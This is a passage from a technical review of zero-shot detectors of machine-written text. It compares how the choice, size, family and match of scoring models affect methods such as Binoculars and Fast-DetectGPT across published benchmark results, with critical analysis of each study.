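| Fast-DetectGPT, numerator | Instruct | Base weights the alternatives, instruct scores them | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Binoculars | Instruct | Base weights the alternatives, instruct scores them | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Implicit reward | Instruct | Base scores the same word | 1 | −1 | 0 |

"Mat" is the most machine-like choice under all four. Under the first three, "roof" is the most human-like because it is the least probable. Under the implicit reward, "floor" is the most human-like because instruction tuning halved its probability but did not change the probability of "roof".

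### Changing the pair in Binoculars

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars with four pairs of models. Two pairs contain no instruct model and combine a Llama 2 model with its first-generation predecessor. The table below groups the 25 rows of their published table by pair.

| Scoring model p | Model q that weights the alternatives | Rows | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
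|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-7B | 9 | 0.9975–1.0000 | 23.3–100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-7B | 6 | 0.9988–0.9998 | 94.0–99.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-13B | 8 | 0.9964–0.9999 | 0.3–99.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-2-13B | 2 | 0.9968–0.9986 | 20.9–71.3% |

At a 0.01% false-positive rate, the share of machine texts caught ranges from under 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models, even though AUROC is above 0.99 in every row.

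This spread can't be attributed to the pairs alone, because each row gives the result for one pair on one dataset, and the published table doesn't name the datasets. The default Falcon pair alone ranges from 23% to 100%, so the dataset clearly matters a lot. The rows are also sorted by descending AUROC, and some pairs have many more rows than others, so the table may leave out weaker results. The range for Llama-2-7B could be narrow only because its hardest datasets are missing.

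A few human texts can also determine the share of machine texts caught. The paper's news set has 2,500 human texts, so a 0.01% limit on false alarms allows none, and the most machine-like human text sets the threshold. A 0.1% limit allows two. In one Llama-2-13B row with an AUROC of 0.9968, the share caught rises from 0.32% at the stricter limit to 32% at the looser one. One or two odd human texts could cause a jump that large.

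In one of two further experiments on the same datasets, a single model filled both places in the Binoculars score, so the denominator became that model's entropy. The default pair was best in all three domains, but Falcon-7B paired with itself came close. Much of the benefit of Binoculars therefore seems to come from dividing by the expected surprise, which requires only one model.

In the other experiment, Hans and colleagues kept Falcon-7B as the base model and replaced the instruct model with a copy of Falcon-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions. They tested the copy after 0, 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 training steps. Detection improved almost steadily with more tuning, and Falcon-7B-Instruct did best. But Falcon-7B-Instruct came from a different training run, so its advantage could come from different training data rather than more tuning.

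### The same texts under different models

Another table in the paper gives a fairer comparison of Falcon and Llama and lists its datasets. ChatGPT wrote the machine texts, and the figures are true-positive rates at a 0.01% false-positive rate.

| Texts | Log-perplexity, Falcon | Log-perplexity, Llama | Binoculars, Falcon | Binoculars, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 86% | 86% | 93% | 95% |
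| News | 65% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| Essays | 78% | 42% | 98% | 99% |

Switching from Falcon to Llama nearly halves the detection rate on essays with log-perplexity alone, but changes it by one percentage point with Binoculars. Cross-perplexity alone is even less stable, with an AUROC on news of 0.85 under Falcon and 0.26 under Llama, but the ratio of the two measures works almost perfectly with both. This is good evidence that comparing two models can cancel quirks of the scoring model. However, it covers only one generator, and Binoculars' detection rates are so close to 100% that the model pairs have little room to differ.

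The differences between scoring models return on harder texts. Wang and colleagues used nine choices of scoring model, from 2 to 35 billion parameters, to score the same texts, which OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote from instructions. Two-model detectors do much worse on texts written this way. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC, averaged over seven datasets.

| Score | Lowest AUROC | With | Highest AUROC | With |
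|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.526 | Falcon-7B | 0.814 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.230 | Gemma 4 31B | 0.825 | Falcon-7B |
| Binoculars | 0.472 | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.827 | Falcon-7B |

Both two-model scores vary more than plain likelihood does when the models change. The models also rank differently, with Falcon-7B the worst choice for likelihood and the best for the other two scores. Unlike the 25-row table, these comparisons change only the models, and they show that Binoculars can go from good to worse than guessing as a result.

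Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Each figure below is the average of AUROC and F1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught.

| Score | Gemma-2-2B models | Llama-3.2-1B models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 72.5 | 77.5 | 5.0 |
| Binoculars | 77.8 | 87.7 | 9.9 |
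| Implicit reward | 77.1 | 91.8 | 14.7 |

Adding a second model improved the results with both families, but it also made them depend more on the choice of family. Across all eight pairs Liu and colleagues tried for the implicit reward, the average ranged from 69.7 with Qwen2.5-1.5B to 91.8 with Llama.

Subtracting and dividing can give different answers even with the same two models. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Gemma 4 31B, Fast-DetectGPT, which subtracts, had an AUROC of 0.230, while Binoculars, which divides, had an AUROC of 0.652. Suppose one text has a log-perplexity of 4 bits and a cross-perplexity of 5, and another has 1 and 1.5. The first text is more machine-like by difference (1 bit against 0.5), but the second is more machine-like by ratio (0.67 against 0.8). Fast-DetectGPT also divides by σ, but Wang and colleagues found that removing this step changed its average AUROC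 by at most 0.007 in a test on OLMo's texts.

The two methods also fail differently when the generator's temperature is above 1, which makes unlikely tokens more common. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT could no longer separate human from machine text at these temperatures, while Binoculars gave the machine text such high surprise scores that it looked human.

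### Which quirks cancel

The algebra of Fast-DetectGPT explains why the scoring model still matters. In a given context, let h(t) and m(t) again be the probabilities that a human writer and the generator choose token t. Leaving out σ, the average score of machine text minus the average score of human text is:

Σ [h(t) − m(t)] × log [1/p(t)]

The sampling model q cancels out because its baseline is the same whether a human or a machine writes the next token. The remaining gap in log-perplexity between human and machine text depends on the scoring model p exactly as it did without a baseline. In the two-token language, the scoring model (0.3, 0.7) had a gap of −0.49 bits, and no baseline can make that positive. Binoculars divides the gap by the cross-perplexity, which changes its size but not its sign.

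The baseline therefore reduces noise between contexts without changing the signal within each context. How well it does this still affects detection. When Bao and colleagues kept the generator as the scoring model and changed only the sampling model, the average AUROC was 0.974 with GPT-2 and 0.995 with the larger GPT-J. On Wikipedia passages by GPT-J, using GPT-2 as the sampling model lowered the AUROC from 0.985 to 0.879.

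The corresponding difference for the implicit reward is the instruct model's gap minus the base model's gap, so it depends on both models. If the instruct model in the two-token language is (0.9, 0.1), with a gap of 1.27 bits, a base model of (0.7, 0.3) reduces the difference to 0.78 bits and one of (0.3, 0.7) increases it to 1.76 bits. A base model that separates human from machine text well on its own is a poor choice for the implicit reward, because subtracting its score removes part of the signal.

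Some errors of the scoring model do cancel. Suppose it puts half its probability on tokens that neither the writer nor q would produce. Every plausible token then gets one extra bit, and so does the baseline, so the difference between them stays the same. The ratio moves towards 1, from 1/2 to 2/3 for "mat" in the earlier example, so a threshold for Binoculars would need to change. If instead the scoring model's bits were all too high by the same percentage, the ratio would stay the same and the plain difference would grow. The full Fast-DetectGPT score corrects for this by dividing by σ. The implicit reward cancels only errors that both models make on the words in the text.

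Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars mostly don't remove errors on particular words, especially errors that both models share. If both models give the name of a new drug a very low probability, it has almost no weight under q and hardly changes the baseline, but the log-perplexity includes the name's full negative log-probability. This makes the text look more human, whoever wrote it. The first "capybara" in a reply has the same effect, since the word can change the baseline only for the words after it. In texts that both models have memorised, such as the Constitution, the actual words are more probable than the baseline predicts, so human writing looks machine-made.

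Comparing a fixed pair of models can't correct a weakness they share. *MOSAIC* combines several models and uses the one with the lowest log-perplexity on human text as its reference. This could help if at least one of them predicts the drug's name well, but the result then depends on which models are in the set and whose writing serves as the human sample.

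## Is a larger scoring model a better detector?

Larger language models generally predict text better, but a 2023 experiment found that the smallest scoring models were best at detecting machine text. That result holds for text by small generators and for the curvature score. With other scores and text by large chat models, the scoring model's size makes little difference, and model family matters more.

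### The 2023 experiment

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) looked for an open model that could detect text from an unknown generator. They took human passages from SQuAD (Wikipedia paragraphs) and WritingPrompts (stories), and had a generator continue each passage from its first 20 tokens. Each test pool contained 300 human texts and 300 machine texts.

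They took text from 15 generators, from DistilGPT-2 to ChatGPT, and computed Mitchell and colleagues' curvature score with 23 scoring models. These were all base models from the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, detected ChatGPT's text better than two larger models did. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J-6B, which is worse than guessing. OPT-125M was also the best fully trained scoring model on average. Over the 13 generators that could score their own text, its AUROC was only 0.07 below that of matched scoring.

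A revised version, *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024), added GPT-4 as a generator. On ChatGPT text, the figures rose to 0.86 for OPT-125M, 0.67 for OPT-6.7B and 0.62 for GPT-J, so the order stayed the same but the differences shrank. OPT-125M averaged 0.92 over all 16 generators, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise machine text.

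The 23 scoring models differ in family and training data as well as size, so comparing all of them doesn't isolate the effect of size. For example, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.83 on GPT-4's text, while the slightly smaller Pythia-1.4B had 0.78. But smaller models also did better within families, where the models differ much less in other ways. On GPT-4's text, the AUROC for OPT rose from 0.71 at 6.7 billion parameters to 0.84 at 1.3 billion, 0.89 at 350 million and 0.90 at 125 million. For Pythia, it rose from 0.73 at 2.8 billion to 0.90 at 70 million. With 300 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the larger steps are unlikely to be chance.

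### Training has a similar effect to size

The developers of Pythia published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different stages of training. Mireshghallah and colleagues used six of them as scoring models, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. They report that the final checkpoint was consistently the worst detector and that one of the middle checkpoints was the best. The table gives the AUROC of the curvature score, averaged over 15 generators.

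| Pythia model | 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 410 million | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 160 million | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 70 million | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

These averages only partly support the reported pattern. The final checkpoint is the worst for the 2.8-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter models, but the 2.8-billion model does best at the earliest checkpoint, not a middle one. For the two smallest models, the earliest checkpoint is the worst and the later ones are almost equal.

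In the first column, all five models perform almost equally after 1,000 steps, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. A high parameter count therefore doesn't harm detection by itself. The harm appears as a large model trains and gets better at predicting text. These models all trained on the same collection, so training data can't explain the differences either.

### Why a better language model can be a worse detector

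To find the cause, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the average likelihood and curvature of human and machine texts under three OPT models. OPT-125M gave machine text higher values than human text on both measures. OPT-6.7B gave human text a much higher likelihood than OPT-125M did, and its likelihood for machine text was usually about the same as for human text, or lower. The scoring models tended to give high likelihood to text from generators of their own size or larger, and lower likelihood to text from smaller generators. A small scoring model therefore gives high likelihood to text from a wider range of generators.

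The gap formula predicts much of this for likelihood. The table uses invented numbers, and each sum in it is the entropy of the writing plus the scoring model's extra bits. The small scoring model is also the small generator.

| Writer | Bits per token, small scoring model | Bits per token, large scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Small generator | 3.3 + 0 = 3.3 | 3.3 + 0.4 = 3.7 |
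| Large generator | 2.0 + 1.4 = 3.4 | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

The large scoring model needs fewer extra bits for human text, which on its own would narrow the gap between human and machine text. It also needs extra bits for the small generator's text, because it doesn't share that generator's errors. The gap for the small generator falls from 0.7 bits to −0.7, so a detector that flags low perplexity would mostly flag human text. For the large generator, the extra bits fall by the same amount for human and machine text, so the gap stays at 0.6.

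The 2024 version tests this prediction, because it also reports likelihood, log-rank and rank. On OPT-125M's text, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.99 when OPT-125M itself was the scoring model and 0.40 when OPT-6.7B was. On GPT-4's text, the AUROC was 0.94 with either scoring model.

| Score | GPT-4's text, OPT-125M | GPT-4's text, OPT-6.7B | All 16 generators, OPT-125M | All 16 generators, OPT-6.7B |
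|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Log-rank | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Rank | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that small models are better with all four scores, which is true of the averages. But ten of the 16 generators have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and large scoring models do especially badly on their text. Even in this experiment, the small model was no better at detecting GPT-4's text with likelihood or log-rank, and the results for ChatGPT are similar.

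With curvature, unlike likelihood, the large scoring model does worse on GPT-4's text too. The gap formula for likelihood can't fully explain this, because the curvature score also subtracts the average log-probability of the reworded copies. The curvature gap is therefore the likelihood gap of the originals minus that of the copies. Likelihood alone still works, so the copies probably cause the problem. A strong language model may assign low probability to an awkward rewording whether the original was human or machine text, which would raise the curvature of human text. Mireshghallah and colleagues found higher curvature for human text under the larger model, but they didn't separate the effect of the copies.

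### The smoother-surface hypothesis

Mireshghallah and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that small and partly trained models have not fitted their training data tightly, so their likelihood has a "smoother surface" and is high for other models' text as well as their own. On this account, a larger or longer-trained model would assign high likelihood to a narrower set of texts.

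This is a conjecture. The experiments measured detection rates and the average likelihood and curvature of texts, which are compatible with a smoother surface but don't establish one. One could test the conjecture directly by rewording the same machine texts by increasing amounts and comparing how quickly their likelihood falls under small and large scoring models.

One of their experiments varied the share of tokens reworded from 90% down to 1%. Detection improved as the share fell to 2% and worsened at 1%, possibly because some of the copies were then identical to the original. The experiment shows that the choice of copies matters, but because each model scored its own text, it doesn't explain why small models detect other models' text better.

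The hypothesis is also unnecessary for the likelihood results, because the gap formula already explains them, but it may help explain the curvature results. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that earlier work on membership inference found the opposite effect of size, with larger models better at distinguishing their training texts. They attribute this to memorisation.

### How far the 2023 result reaches

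The experiment is a weak guide to current detectors for other reasons too. GPT-4 is the newest generator in either version, and most of the others are base models that few people would now use to write an essay. The texts continued a human opening, whereas chatbot users typically give an instruction. The texts were also probably short, since a separate test of length stopped at 200 tokens. In that test, each model again scored its own text, and detection improved little beyond 75 to 100 tokens.

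Both versions report only AUROC, so performance at a low false-positive rate is unknown. The revised version also tests whether paraphrasing the machine text defeats the detectors. On text from four OPT models, paraphrasing lowered the average AUROC of OPT-125M from 0.95 to 0.84 and that of OPT-6.7B from 0.50 to 0.40. The smaller model was still the better detector, but most of the models that generated the text were again small.

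### Larger proprietary models as detectors

In *Glimpse*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) directly disputed the finding. They wanted to use OpenAI's models with Fast-DetectGPT, which needs a probability for every possible token. But the API returned probabilities only for each token in the text and a few of the most likely alternatives (five in the main tests).

Their method, Glimpse, estimates the missing probabilities. Its simplest form makes each further candidate less likely than the one before by a constant factor, chosen so that all the probabilities sum to one. Glimpse doesn't need to identify these tokens, because Fast-DetectGPT's baseline and standard deviation depend only on the probabilities.

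The tests mixed news, stories and biomedical answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table's last column leaves out ChatGPT and GPT-4 so that none of its scoring is matched.

| Scoring model | Parameters | AUROC, all five generators | AUROC, Claude and Gemini only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 0.937 | 0.932 |
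| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| GPT-4 | not given | 0.955 | 0.946 |

The larger models do better even on other companies' text, so matched scoring can't be the whole explanation. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from Babbage and Davinci in their tuning, and Bao and colleagues ran them with different prompts. Comparing Babbage with Davinci is a better test of size. Davinci has about 135 times as many parameters, and its average AUROC is 0.018 higher.

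Size helped more outside English. On ChatGPT's text in Chinese, Russian, Urdu, Indonesian, Arabic and Bulgarian, the AUROC was 0.895 with Babbage, 0.937 with Davinci and 0.977 with GPT-3.5. A small model may predict some languages too poorly to distinguish likely words from unlikely ones, though this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Babbage did best at false-positive rates below 0.1%, but this is weak evidence that small models suit users who need very few false positives. Each mixed test had only 450 human texts, so a single human text sets the threshold at those rates.

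Size can be a misleading guide to how well scoring models from different families detect machine text. Among four open models, GPT-Neo and Phi-2 both have 2.7 billion parameters, but GPT-Neo averaged 0.906 and Phi-2 averaged 0.679. The larger Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B fell between them, at 0.746 and 0.787, so whether a larger model looks better depends on which smaller one it is compared with. Part of GPT-Neo's lead may come from its set-up, since it used GPT-J as a separate sampling model and the other three were used alone.

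### Size within a family

The implicit reward score gives a cleaner comparison, because Liu and colleagues tested it with two model sizes in each of three families. The figures are again averages of AUROC and F1 on the DetectRL benchmark, and each size refers to a base model and its instruct version.

| Family | Smaller pair | Result | Larger pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 91.8 | 3 billion | 91.1 |
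| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 82.8 | 1.5 billion | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 73.2 | 1.5 billion | 69.7 |

The smaller pair scores higher in every comparison, but by less than one point in two of the three families. Switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2 at half a billion parameters adds 9.6 points, far more than any change in size. Wang and colleagues also found that changing families affected performance more than changing size within one.

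Liu and colleagues tested no models above 3 billion parameters, but *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark. The next table gives AUROC averaged over DetectRL's tests of different domains, generators and attacks.

| Score | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.806 | not tested | 0.802 |
| Log-rank | 0.807 | not tested | 0.775 |
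| Binoculars | 0.925 | not tested | 0.923 |
| Implicit reward | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.984 |

Likelihood and Binoculars perform almost the same with the larger model, while log-rank does a little worse and the implicit reward a little better. The 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier Llama release and a different team ran it, so these small differences may not be due to size. None of them is close to the fall from 0.92 to 0.54 in the average curvature results for OPT. On these texts, a monitor could use the 1-billion-parameter model and save most of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

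The ranking of models also depends on what the detector reads from them. *RepreGuard* (2025) uses a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an AUROC of 0.947, but Phi-2 reached 0.941, and a 2-billion-parameter instruct version of Gemma reached 0.928, ahead of most of the 7-billion-parameter models. Phi-2 had been the weakest of the four open models with Fast-DetectGPT, so size alone can't explain its poor result there.

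## Must the scoring model resemble the generator?

Scoring text with the model that generated it usually works best in experiments, but family resemblance is a poor guide to which other models will work well. Many detectors rely on the scoring model being the generator or a close relative, which would make sense if a model's family matters more than its size. Several methods try to make a scoring model imitate the generator, but training a scoring model on one chatbot's text also helps it detect text from others.

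### Nine models score one another's text

Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, gave nine open models the first 30 tokens of 500 BBC news articles and had each model write continuations of 150–200 tokens. Each model then scored all nine sets of continuations, along with 500 human articles for comparison. The table gives Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for each generator (rows) and scoring model (columns). The generator and scoring model are the same on the diagonal.

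| Generator | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B | GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-2 XL | gpt-oss 20B | OPT 2.7B | Qwen 3B | Falcon 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-J | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
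| gpt-oss | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| OPT | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Qwen | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Falcon | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The average AUROC is 0.94 when a model scores its own text and 0.71 when it scores another model's. Eight of the nine models reach at least 0.96 on their own text. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reaches only 0.68. Five other models do better on its text, led by Qwen at 0.88. Yet on the other models' text, only Qwen has a higher average than gpt-oss. An appendix lists Llama 3 8B in place of gpt-oss, so the model may be mislabelled, but whichever model it was, it detected its own text poorly.

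GPT-J and GPT-Neo score each other's text poorly in the table, although Sun and colleagues cite them as an example of models with a shared lineage scoring each other's text well. GPT-Neo has an AUROC of 0.61 on GPT-J's text, and GPT-J has 0.58 on GPT-Neo's. The research group EleutherAI built both models as well as GPT-NeoX, and the six pairings among these three average 0.65, which is below the average for mismatched pairs. The best mismatched results come from unrelated models, such as Qwen on GPT-Neo's text and OPT on DeepSeek's, both at 0.95.

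The results also depend on which of the two models does the scoring. OPT detects DeepSeek's text almost perfectly, but DeepSeek reaches only 0.62 on OPT's text. A symmetric measure of resemblance can't explain this difference, because it would be the same whichever model did the scoring.

Mismatched scoring averages 0.71, but using the best mismatched model for each generator raises the average to 0.89, only 0.05 below matched scoring. However, a monitor would have to know which model was best for each generator. For GPT-J's text it was gpt-oss, which nobody would have picked for its similarity to GPT-J.

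### Other scores and commercial generators

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with four simpler scores. They also applied all five scores to MIRAGE, a benchmark of texts by 17 models, 13 of them closed. Its texts are 90–220 words long, and some are human drafts that a model polished or rewrote.

| Score | News, matched | News, mismatched | MIRAGE, average | MIRAGE, worst scoring model | MIRAGE, best scoring model |
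|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Log-rank | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

Entropy works better when the scoring model differs from the generator, probably because a different model assigns these continuations lower likelihood than human news and has higher entropy at each token. Sun and colleagues appear to count high entropy as a sign of machine text, since in their other tests entropy scores below 0.5 on the generators where likelihood does well, and likelihood scores below 0.5 where entropy does well. The mismatch would then push likelihood's detection score below 0.5 and raise entropy's to 0.71.

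On MIRAGE, Fast-DetectGPT averages 0.93 with the best scoring model and 0.47 with the worst, but the paper defines these figures in two ways. According to the table's caption, each figure is a single model's average over all generator families. If so, one fixed scoring model reaches 0.93, and matching the model to each family could add little. According to an appendix, however, the best and worst models were picked separately for each family, in which case reaching 0.93 requires already knowing which model suits which family.

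A chart of the results by family fits the caption better. The best result for each family ranges from 0.92 for Claude to 1.00 for Llama and averages 0.97, while the worst result for each family averages 0.41. But the chart covers ten scoring models instead of nine, so it doesn't settle the question.

### What the mismatch bound limits

Sun and colleagues back their experiments with a theorem. Let P be the generator's distribution over whole texts and Q the scoring model's, and let T(x) be a detection score that always lies between −B and B. The difference between the average score of texts drawn from P and texts drawn from Q is a sum over all texts:

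|E_P[T] − E_Q[T]| = |Σ T(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)]| ≤ B × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the last sum is at most √(2 KL(P‖Q)), with the divergence in natural logarithms. Therefore:

|E_P[T] − E_Q[T]| ≤ B × √(2 KL(P‖Q))

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the best scoring model is the one with the smallest divergence from the generator. The two averages in the theorem use the same score T and differ only in who wrote the text. When a monitor switches scoring models, T changes while the text stays the same, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

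A limit on how far the mean score of machine text can move also doesn't determine the AUROC, which depends on the human scores and the spread of both sets of scores as well. Suppose human texts score 0 on average and machine texts 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98. If a new scoring model lowers the machine average to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.92. If it also halves both standard deviations, the AUROC rises to above 0.99. If it instead lowers the human average by the same amount as the machine average, the AUROC stays at 0.98.

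The two-token language from earlier shows the same thing for divergence itself. The generator's token probabilities are (0.9, 0.1). A scoring model with probabilities (0.7, 0.3) diverges from it by 0.12 per token in natural logarithms, yet ranks ten-token texts exactly as the generator does, so the mismatch doesn't lower AUROC. A model with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) diverges by 0.37 and can't detect anything.

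The bound is also too loose to be useful for texts of ordinary length. Two averages between −B and B can differ by at most 2B, and the bound reaches 2B once the divergence is 2. Divergence adds up over tokens, so at 0.12 per token it reaches 2 within 18 tokens, and the news continuations had at least 150.

### Scoring short social media posts

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested mismatched scoring on posts for X (formerly Twitter) about contested subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o described the topic and stance of each human post, and four chatbots wrote new posts from the descriptions. The table gives the AUROC for two scores and three scoring models. The Llama models are instruct versions.

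| Generator | Fast-DetectGPT: GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Likelihood: GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With Fast-DetectGPT, matched scoring isn't always best, even among these three models. On Llama 3 8B's posts, the much older GPT-2 has an AUROC of 0.86, while Llama 3 8B itself has only 0.75. With likelihood, the smaller Llama detects Llama 3 8B's posts almost as well as Llama 3 8B does. When Llama 3 8B scores the smaller Llama's posts, the mismatch lowers the AUROC by 0.10 with likelihood and by 0.35 with Fast-DetectGPT. Both Llamas also detect text from OpenAI's models well with likelihood. On news, however, Sun and colleagues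 found that Fast-DetectGPT held up better than likelihood under mismatch.

At a 1% false-positive rate, matched likelihood caught 52% of Llama 3 8B's posts. Matched Fast-DetectGPT caught less than 2%.

Dawkins and colleagues then considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model on real posts and keeps it private. They tuned each chatbot on either 800 or 2,000 posts, for between 3 cents and 26 dollars. A monitor might still have the original model (the parent) or a sibling, which is a version tuned on 2,000 posts if the attacker used 800, or on 800 if the attacker used 2,000.

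| Tuned generator | Fast-DetectGPT: itself | Parent | Sibling | Likelihood: itself | Parent | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 800 posts | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 posts | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, 800 posts | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 posts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

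Even the better of the two closest relatives, the parent and the sibling, falls 0.07 to 0.11 short of the generator itself. The parent is the better scoring model for Fast-DetectGPT in three of the four cases, but the sibling is slightly better for likelihood in every case. Dawkins and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a parent is better than a sibling, and say that this holds for the other scores too. Fast-DetectGPT is not much use on tuned versions of GPT-4o, where no available scoring model got it above 0.56.

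### Why some studies find that matching matters less

In an earlier cross-detection study, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that one small model, OPT-125M, came within 0.07 of matched scoring on average. The drop in the news experiment was 0.23, but that is an average over all mismatched pairs, whereas OPT-125M was the best of 23 scoring models. The best single scoring model in the news experiment, Qwen, averaged 0.76 on the other eight models' text, which is 0.18 below matched scoring. The different ways of summarising the results therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

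Text length and prompts probably don't explain the rest of the difference between the studies, because both used short continuations of human openings. The studies used different models and different scores, with the earlier one computing curvature from reworded copies. Sun and colleagues tested no scoring model as small as OPT-125M, but the smallest of their nine, GPT-2 XL, performed worst on other models' text.

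*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker dependence on the scoring model when identifying which of ten recent models had written a whole book, a different task from telling machine text from human text. Its method, TRACE, uses a small scoring model to compute the entropy at each token and maps how often one level of entropy follows another. It then looks for the most similar map among books by known models.

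Shetty and colleagues compared GPT-2 with two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, as scoring models for TRACE. They averaged F1 scores separately over five authors with 10 to 35 training books each and five with only three to five. With the larger sets, the three models scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on books in familiar genres. With the smaller sets, they scored between 0.51 and 0.71, or between 0.33 and 0.70 with another way of comparing the maps. Shetty and colleagues describe TRACE as considerably robust to the choice of scoring model, but that is clearly true only when there are plenty of training books. Even then, the claim does not hold for authors missing from the training set. With the second way of comparing maps, the score for recognising an unknown author ranged from 0.37 with GPT-2 to 0.69 with Gemma.

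The books averaged 49,000 words, and TRACE's entropy version needed about 10,000 tokens before its results levelled off. Length probably helps, because an average over so many tokens has little noise. But the method also builds new maps and sets a new threshold for each scoring model, so a model's quirks affect both the known books and the unknown one. Sun and Cai also refitted their regression for each scoring model, and it was similarly stable.

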